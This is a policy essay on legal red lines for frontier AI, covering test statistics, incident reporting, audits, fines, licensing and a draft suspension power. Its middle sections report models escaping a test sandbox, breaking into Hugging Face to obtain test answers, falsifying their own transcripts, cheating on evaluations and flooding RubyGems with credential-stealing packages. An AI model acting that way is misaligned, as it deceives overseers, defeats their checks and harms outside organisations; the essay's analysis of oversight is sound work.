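All four examples describe a particular danger, and a new danger may not fit any of them. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) proposes setting red lines on the priorities that guide a model's choices instead of listing forbidden cases. Lee argues that someone who knows a model almost always ranks security above freedom can predict trouble in medicine, law and education without writing a rule for each.

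To measure this, Lee gave seven models thousands of short scenarios and made them choose between two of ten basic values, such as security, power and care for others. Other rounds compared types of evidence and sources of information, bringing the total to about 397,000 answers. A value's win rate is how often a model chooses it when it is one of the two options. One proposed signal is a win rate of 95% or more for security, which only OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano reached, at 96.6%. Lee gives a model a "watch signal" if a value has either an abnormal rank or an abnormally large lead, and a "confirmed risk" if it has both.

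The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, unlike most expert judgments about weapons. But Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the answers predict how a model behaves in open-ended writing. Lee also set the thresholds using the same seven models, so "abnormal" means different from the others, and a fault they all shared would count as normal. A company could train its model to give balanced answers to the quiz without changing anything else. The models' priorities also shift with the setting, and in defence scenarios six of the seven put security first.

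The larger limitation of Lee's test is that a model can have dangerous abilities without having bad priorities. A model that ranks care for others highly can still give useful help to a patient attacker who hides their purpose. A regulator could use the test to choose which models to examine more closely, but the test is not yet a sound basis for banning one.

### Ways to revise a line

Drafters should therefore expect to get some of the details wrong. The methods of correcting them differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

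| Method | Who changes the line | If nobody acts | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated rule-making | An agency, within limits set by the legislature | The old line stays | Companies lobby the agency or tie it up in court |
| Scheduled review | The legislature, after a report due on a fixed date | The old line stays | The report arrives and legislators ignore it |
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by voting to renew the law | The line disappears | Opponents only need to delay the vote |
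| Two-tier line | Nobody, because new evidence moves a model between tiers | The model stays under the lower tier's restrictions | Everyone comes to treat the lower tier as normal |

Delegating the power to an agency is the quickest way to change a number or a test. This suits the technical parts of a red line, such as the list of laboratory tasks, because the agency can replace a task that has become too easy without reopening the argument about whether to ban anything. The prohibition itself should stay in the statute, where one official cannot remove it.

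Scheduled review is a weaker way to update red lines than it looks. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing, but the Grok scandal, rather than this review, prompted the ban on intimate deepfakes. Even with the public anger over Grok, the ban took eleven months from the first calls in Parliament to apply. A review still helps if the law requires the government to publish the evidence and answer each recommendation by a deadline.

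A sunset clause pressures legislators to revisit a ban, but the ban lapses if they do nothing, which is the wrong default when the harm is irreversible. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A drafter who wants a deadline can instead make permission to release a class of models expire unless somebody renews it.

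Two-tier lines are the most promising option for harms that are hard to measure. gentic.news argues that a single final threshold biases judgements towards "not crossed", since the evidence is usually incomplete and a company needs strong grounds to declare that its model has reached the worst category. A lower tier can require action when the evidence leaves doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies acted on such doubt in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

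For biology, the lower tier could begin when quick tests fail to rule out such help. The developer could then offer the model only to vetted users, and would have to pay for an independent trial. If the trial showed that the model stayed under the limit, general release could go ahead. Otherwise the upper tier, an absolute ban on general release, would apply. Only the upper tier is a red line, but the lower one would keep the model from the public until the trial was finished.

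Requiring a trial would cause delays. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Few frontier models would now pass the quick tests, so most would wait months for trial results, and their developers would press for the trial to become a formality. The law should therefore keep the restrictions in place until the trial is complete, so that a company gains nothing by being slow.

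### Stale lines and lines that move

A red line that nobody updates may forbid something that has turned out to be harmless, or it may rely on a test that a dangerous model can pass. People also lose respect for a law that bans ordinary products, which makes its useful parts harder to enforce.

A line that moves whenever a company reaches it isn't a limit. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed its description of the CB-2 threshold in 2026, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. The old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

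It may be one, and a more specific test is usually better. But the timing is uncomfortable, because Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 while stating that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description sounds closer to the old wording of CB-2 than to the new. The company applied protections anyway, so the change may have made little practical difference. If CB-2 had been a legal ban, though, the rewording could have decided whether Anthropic was allowed to sell the model.

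Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the tests of Mythos Preview. In legal terms, the company has replaced rules with a standard it applies to itself. This is a reasonable response to poor tests, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has changed its mind.

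For irreversible harms, a line that is too easy to loosen is more dangerous than one that stays too strict. An outdated line that is too strict costs money and delays useful products, and the companies that lose by it will complain to legislators constantly. Nobody has the same incentive to complain about a line that is too weak. Loosening a line should therefore be harder than tightening it. An agency could tighten a line at once if new evidence appeared, but would need to publish its reasons and wait, perhaps for six months, before loosening one. A looser line should also apply only to models whose training starts after the change, so that no company can get the limit moved for a model it has already built.

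## Proving that a company has crossed the line

A drafter who has settled the wording and the numbers still has to decide what would prove a breach. The company holds most of the evidence because it runs the model, keeps the records and employs the people who understand them. A regulator usually sees the company's test results first. It may then get outside tests, audits, incident reports and, occasionally, a tip from an employee.

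### The company's own tests

A developer can test a model earlier and more often than anyone else. It has the version without safeguards and can repeat a test after each round of training. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's law relies on this advantage. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence and then checks their claims.

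A bad result on a company's own test is good evidence of a breach, since the company has no motive to invent one. But the company chose the test, so a good result is weaker evidence that it complied. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that ran an easy test can truthfully report that its model passed.

A model that passes even a demanding test may still sometimes give forbidden answers. If it gives them to a share p of requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If a tester sees no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, the same rule that applied to years without a catastrophe.

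A test of 3,000 trials with no forbidden answers cannot distinguish a true rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 1,000. At ten million requests a day, the higher rate would produce 10,000 forbidden answers.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

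Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Software can easily send the requests, but someone has to judge the answers. At five minutes each, three million answers would take experts 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. A company would probably use another AI model to judge them, but if that model detects only half of the failures, the company needs twice as many trials.

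The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests use a trick the testers never thought of, and that it works 5% of the time. The model would then give 5,000 forbidden answers a day, despite a perfect record in the tests. People who want forbidden help keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

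If a law forbids a model from ever giving certain kinds of help, one confirmed failure proves a breach, but no number of clean trials can prove compliance.

### Outside tests before release

Outside testers have less reason to choose easy tests, and they may try tricks that the developer's staff overlooked. But they usually need the company's permission. The federal government's early-access scheme is voluntary. The state laws only require a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and it may lawfully report that none did.

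Testing a dangerous ability can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI turned off the filters that block risky cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Such a test would be riskier at an outside laboratory with weaker security than OpenAI's, so a law that requires outside testing should also set standards for containing the model.

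Cheating makes the results less reliable too. According to Arnold and Llerena, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. Testers therefore need the full record of what a model did as well as its score. They should keep that record where the model cannot alter it, because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation.

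### Audits of what the company did

An audit examines the company instead of the model. An auditor can read test logs, emails and meeting minutes to find out whether staff tested the version they released, reran a failed test until it passed, or ignored a warning.

The Illinois General Assembly passed a law that will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose its risk assessments. The auditor must also describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls.

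The auditor can do all of this without giving an opinion on whether the model is safe. A company that had promised only to consider extra safeguards could pass that part of the audit by producing minutes of a meeting where it considered them. An audit would be much more useful if the law contained a red line, because the auditor could then check the company's conduct against the statute as well as the company's own promises.

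The company and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. But the company chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. The company has to provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on company premises.

The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but may need to read it first to know whether there are grounds to sue.

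Investigations after an accident can have similar limits. Mission Local reported that OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the Hugging Face attack, but that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. A court would need those facts to decide whether the company was at fault.

### Incident reports

An incident report can show that a failure has happened in the real world, which no pre-release test can do. Counsel Stack's copy of the California code gives that state's deadline for reporting incidents, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's.

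| Jurisdiction | Usual deadline | When the time starts | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
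| European Union | "Without undue delay" | The AI Act sets no number of days | No separate deadline in the duty |

The definition of an incident matters more than these deadlines. All three states use the term "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a model escapes control. A foreign government could steal a model's weights without triggering the duty if nobody was hurt. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

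The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. The falsified transcripts are evidence of deception, but OpenAI could argue that one break-in with limited damage does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the report before they can judge whether the risk is greater. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

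OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. Hugging Face had detected and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI also told the European Commission's AI Office about the attack, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The case for reporting was stronger because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released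 to the public on 9 July.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of this incident, and has not said whether it notified the office of a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain any failure to report.

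A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Suppose a model sends a false tip about a murder to a police website, and its developer finds out two months later. If nobody was hurt, the state laws probably wouldn't require a report. Even if they did, the reporting period would start only when the developer found out.

To fix these gaps, LawAI recommends that California require reports of events a company can observe, whether or not they cause harm. Its list includes theft of unreleased weights, a model bypassing its developer's controls, and a cyberattack a model carries out by itself. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because outsiders cannot tell whether the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was trained with enough computation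 to count as a frontier model.

These changes are sensible, and an observable event is easier to prove than a "materially increased" risk. California currently requires incident reports to include little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and the emergency office cannot order a follow-up. LawAI proposes letting the office demand records and testimony, and requiring companies to preserve the evidence for five years.

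If prosecutors can use a company's own incident report to prove a breach, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. Aviation authorities deal with this by waiving some sanctions for people who report. Forgiving the breach itself would make a red line optional, but the law could reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly and increase it for one that hides what happened.

### Whistleblowers

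An employee can reveal things an outsider wouldn't know to ask for, such as a test result the company left out of its report. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California's law protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). It also requires developers to maintain an internal process for reporting concerns (McGuireWoods, 2025). Illinois adopted these protections, but New York did not, according to DLA Piper.

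A version of the Illinois bill that preceded the final Act shows how such protection can work. It bars developers from punishing these employees for telling officials about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to stop them from doing so. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update whoever used it every month on the investigation. Directors and officers see the complaints each quarter, except those about themselves.

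The protected group is narrow. An engineer who finds a suppressed test result while repairing a server may not count as someone responsible for safety incidents, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A contractor who ran the test is not an employee. In a team of six, the manager can guess who made an anonymous complaint. Red-line rules should protect everyone who works on the model, including contractors and outside testers. One person's account may be mistaken or incomplete, so a regulator should usually treat it as a reason to demand the records.

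### Who should have to prove it

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof often decides the case. Suppose the law bans any model that gives forbidden help more than once in a million requests, and the only evidence is 3,000 trials in which the model gave no such help. A perfect model could have produced that result, but so could one that gives forbidden help once in a thousand requests, a thousand times the limit. The company therefore wins if the state has to prove a breach, and loses if it has to prove its own compliance.

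Under the American state laws, the attorney general has to prove that a company broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a misleading statement. Governments normally bear the burden of proof when they want to punish someone, and this protects companies from officials who merely dislike them. But it works badly for irreversible harms, because there may be no proof until people have already been harmed.

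For those harms, the developer should have to prove compliance before release. It has the model, the records and the money for tests, and a product that is wrongly delayed can still go on sale later. Because this burden of proof would ban almost everything if taken literally, the statute has to specify which trial and what result are sufficient, as in the biology trial with novices.

Every trial a company runs also has to count. At 95% confidence, a model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company can repeat the trial 14 times and submit the best result, that chance rises to 51%. Companies should have to register every trial before it starts and report all the results.

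After a company releases an AI system, the state should have to prove a breach before it imposes a fine. But if the company has deleted its logs or refused access, the law could presume a breach unless the company proves otherwise, so that companies don't benefit from destroying or withholding evidence.

### Licensed verifiers and resident examiners

A company's proof has to be checked by competent people, and few governments employ enough of them. Under one proposal, the government would license private verifiers for companies to hire. California has recently enacted a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A report that the governor's administration published in November recommends mandatory independent testing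 throughout training, development and deployment.

Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom plans an executive order to prepare state agencies for such laws before they pass. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification and full incident reporting into law. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the verifiers.

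Private verifiers can pay more than a government agency and hire faster. But if companies choose who checks them, a strict verifier loses customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Licensing verifiers doesn't by itself remove the incentive to be lenient. The regulator could instead assign a verifier to each company and pay it from a fund that all the companies finance.

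The government could also station its own examiners inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. A resident examiner could watch how a company uses a model internally, months before any release. The examiner would hear about a cancelled test the same week, while a yearly auditor might never learn of it.

Placing six examiners at each of the five largest developers would cost $15 million a year, at $500,000 per examiner including overheads. That is far less than the cost of one frontier training run, so cost is a weak objection for these companies. It is a stronger objection for small firms, which is a reason to place examiners only at companies training the most capable models.

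Capture is harder to prevent. Examiners who share an office with a company's staff may start to adopt their assumptions, and may hope to work there later. The pool of experts is also small. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives incident reports. Governments can rotate examiners between companies and bar them, for perhaps two years, from joining a company they have examined, although too long a ban would discourage good people from taking the job.

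Secrecy creates problems for both systems. A verifier that holds details of several companies' models would attract spies, and a full account of how a model failed a weapons test might help someone build the weapon. Examiners should therefore work on the company's premises and leave the most dangerous material there. But the public then has to trust people whose evidence it can't see. The law could require examiners to publish the verdict, the number of trials and the number of failures, none of which would help an attacker much, and to give the regulator everything else.

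## Powers to stop a company, and penalties

A regulator that can prove a breach also needs the power to act on it. It might demand more information, order the company to fix the model, take the model off the market, fine the company, refuse it a licence or prosecute the people responsible. The European Union has most of these powers. California and New York can do little under their AI laws except fine companies. The US federal government forced a company to withdraw two models in 2026, but it used export controls, which Congress wrote to keep goods and technology away from foreign rivals.

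| Power | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, including access to the model | Mainly the plans and reports the laws require | Voluntary access before release |
| Order a fix | Yes | No specific power | No specific power |
| Block or withdraw a model | Yes | No specific power | Only indirectly, through export controls |
| Fine | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million for a first violation | For breaking export rules |
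| License models | No | No | No |
| Prosecute | Left to national law | Not under these laws | For wilfully breaking export rules |

Courts can also award damages to victims, or order a company to stop at a private group's request, but only if somebody sues.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU. It can request documents and, if these leave doubts, test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including the source code and weights. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal which tests they ran, so that it can't train its next model to pass them.

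*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a model's provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, which usually costs the company far more, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably require the measure to be proportionate anyway, but a drafter should attach the strictest condition to the strongest power.

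In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it. The Commission's implementing regulation sets no time limit on such an order and does not require a hearing first. A company might argue that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself this power, because such regulations are supposed to fill in the details of an Act.

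Companies have more protection against fines. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited against it, and its outside lawyers and experts can read most of the rest of the file in confidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

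### The AI Office's first four months

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received one, most of which had not been in informal contact with the Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

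On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that it had not previously linked that power to specific incidents in public. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, in one case breaking into Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and is assessing their replies.

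Any case would begin with an argument over whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the attacks happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. To avoid this argument, drafters should state that a red line covers models a company is still training or testing.

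Four months without a formal case isn't slow for a new regulator, and the Commission has to build cases that will survive in court. But the leading developers release new models every few months, so a model may be obsolete before the Commission reaches a decision on it.

### How large a fine has to be

A company that breaks one of the EU's bans, such as the one on social scoring, faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The maximum percentage for selling a nudification app is therefore more than twice that for negligently mishandling the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

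For small companies, the maximum fine for breaking a ban is the lower of the two amounts, according to the copy of Article 99 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. One of those amounts is 7% of the previous year's sales, so if a court took this literally, a regulator couldn't fine a start-up that had no sales that year. This may not matter much for social scoring, but a red line on weapons should have a minimum fine that doesn't depend on sales.

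The American caps are much lower for large companies. California's is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes.

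A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught and fined, is greater than the company's gain from the breach. Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue releases a model 30 days before finishing a required safety trial, and this adds 10% to its revenue for those days. Ignoring costs, the company gains about $550 million. If its chance of being caught and fined is one in four, the fine has to exceed $2.2 billion to deter it, which is more than 2,000 times California's cap.

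A state might argue that each day or each customer is a separate violation, which could greatly raise the total penalty. Companies also care about their reputations. The caps may therefore be adequate for a late incident report, but they would be far too low for crossing a red line.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover keeps up with a company's size better, though it can lag badly. The EU calculates its fines on the previous financial year. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales, but far fewer for one growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, the year's total would be $5.6 billion and the maximum 3% fine $168 million, which is less than one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A drafter could avoid this by using turnover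 from the 12 months before the decision.

Daily penalties put pressure on a company to end an ongoing breach. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the AI Office can impose them for the AI systems it supervises, at up to 5% of average daily turnover. But a company whose breach raises its revenue by 10% would still gain more revenue than it paid in penalties. For a red line, the authority therefore needs the power to stop the model, with fines for a company that disobeys.

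### Prosecution and licensing

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines, but criminal courts can imprison the people who made the decisions, including those at a start-up with no money to pay a fine. However, prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it would be unfair to imprison an engineer for misjudging what "unreasonable risk" meant. The threat of prison would also discourage staff from reporting mistakes. Criminal penalties therefore suit deliberate, clearly defined acts, such as falsifying a safety trial or keeping a model on sale after an order to withdraw it.

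The California and New York laws create no crimes of this kind, but American export law punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. An executive could therefore go to prison for knowingly defying an export order on a model, but if the executive knowingly ignored the company's own safety framework, the company would face only a civil penalty.

Under a licensing system, a company can't release a model until the government agrees, whereas under an ordinary ban it can release the model until the government intervenes. Licensing suits irreversible harms, where the developer should have to prove compliance before release.

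Officials can abuse their control of the licence to get other things they want. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China, where a registration process for AI products became a licensing regime. The Chinese government now has a veto over which AI products its citizens use and what content those products may produce. The institute warns that an American administration able to block a laboratory's revenue could extract concessions too.

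This is a serious objection to a licence with vague conditions. It is weaker against a licence that depends on a single published test, such as the biology trial with novices, because an official would have no legal ground to refuse a model that passed. But somebody has to run the test and interpret the result, so some room for pressure remains.

### How Washington came to control releases

The Trump administration came into office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. By the spring of 2026, worries about AI-driven cyberattacks had led it to draft an executive order on government access to the most capable models before their release. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, and other technology leaders stopped the signing. The loudest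 objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China, but some also feared that voluntary review would become licensing.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the proposed access period from 90 days to at most 30 and expressly created no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai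 released a model anyone could download and run. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records its objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July.

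The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

After more incidents in which models broke into outside systems, the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

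1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, so a company that misses a deadline under it breaks no law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).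 The auditors are therefore due to be hired a month before the standards are due.

Congress has not replaced any of this with a statute. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The maximum daily penalty for one violation equals about two minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

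Efforts to override state AI laws have not succeeded in Congress either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a national law to replace them. The order can't repeal a state law, so California's law remains in force and New York's is due to begin on 1 January.

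The case for a single national rule is reasonable, since a developer can't sensibly train a different model for every state. But if Congress overrode the state laws and relied on the accord instead, developers would face no fines, rather than the small ones in state law. An override should take effect only when a federal limit at least as strict is in force.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

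The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The argument is persuasive after June, because a company now knows that the government can make it withdraw a model. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its filters over several rounds of negotiation before officials accepted the release of Fable 5. A company that needs official approval in practice is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that nobody has published the conditions.

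Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing requirement in the June order, because it needed authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either. That may be correct, but courts can only block a requirement that somebody challenges. OpenAI chose to cooperate, and a company that expects to need approval for its next model has good reason not to sue over its current one.

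Export controls do have a statute behind them, which makes them harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves a company with narrower grounds, such as a breach of its constitutional rights. But export controls are poorly suited to this danger, because if foreign criminals could use a jailbreak to launch cyberattacks, American criminals could too. The order dealt with the risk from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality.

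Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. An official who can delay a model on vague security grounds could also delay one whose answers embarrass the president, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models raised a similar fear. Cato is open to some kinds of oversight, since Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls a voluntary commitment between the White House and the companies "in many ways a positive step".

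The administration's case rests on speed and flexibility. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, and says the companies are doing "tremendous self-policing". An informal system can also respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. Washington got two models withdrawn the same evening it gave the order. The European Commission has a detailed statute, but in early December it had still not opened a formal case over attacks that became public in the summer. That difference matters if a model could cause a catastrophe within days.

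But improvisation also harms companies. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, the result the administration most wanted to avoid. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden technology adviser, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "almost vibes-based system". Flexibility is most useful when a government has staff who can judge the evidence.

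A legislature can let officials act quickly and still bind them by rules. Under the EU's interim orders, for example, officials can act first and prove the full case later. The US has no federal statute that both lets the government do this for a dangerous model and limits how it does so.

### Writing a lawful stop power

Such a statute needs a stated trigger, a deadline, written reasons and review by a court. A short version might read:

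> If the authority has credible evidence that a model fails the test in this Act, it may order the developer to suspend the model. The order must set out that evidence and the result that would end the suspension. The order expires after 14 days unless the authority has asked a court to extend it, in which case it continues until the court decides.

The trigger for suspension should be crossing the red line itself. If the law bans the general release of models that at least double novices' success in the laboratory trial, evidence that a model does so justifies suspending it, but output that insults the president does not. For jailbreaks, the law would have to specify what a jailbreak must unlock and how reliably, because users often find small ways around safeguards.

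"Credible evidence" is a low standard, but it is acceptable for a 14-day order. To extend the order, the authority should have to show the court that the model probably fails the test, unless the company has withheld or destroyed the records needed to decide the question.

The deadline applies to the authority because a company losing millions of dollars a day may agree to almost anything if officials delay. Under the draft above, a suspension ends automatically only if the authority fails to apply to the court in time. If it also ended when the court was slow to rule, a dangerous model could return to the market because a judge was busy. The law should also require the court to give these cases priority, perhaps by deciding them within 30 days.

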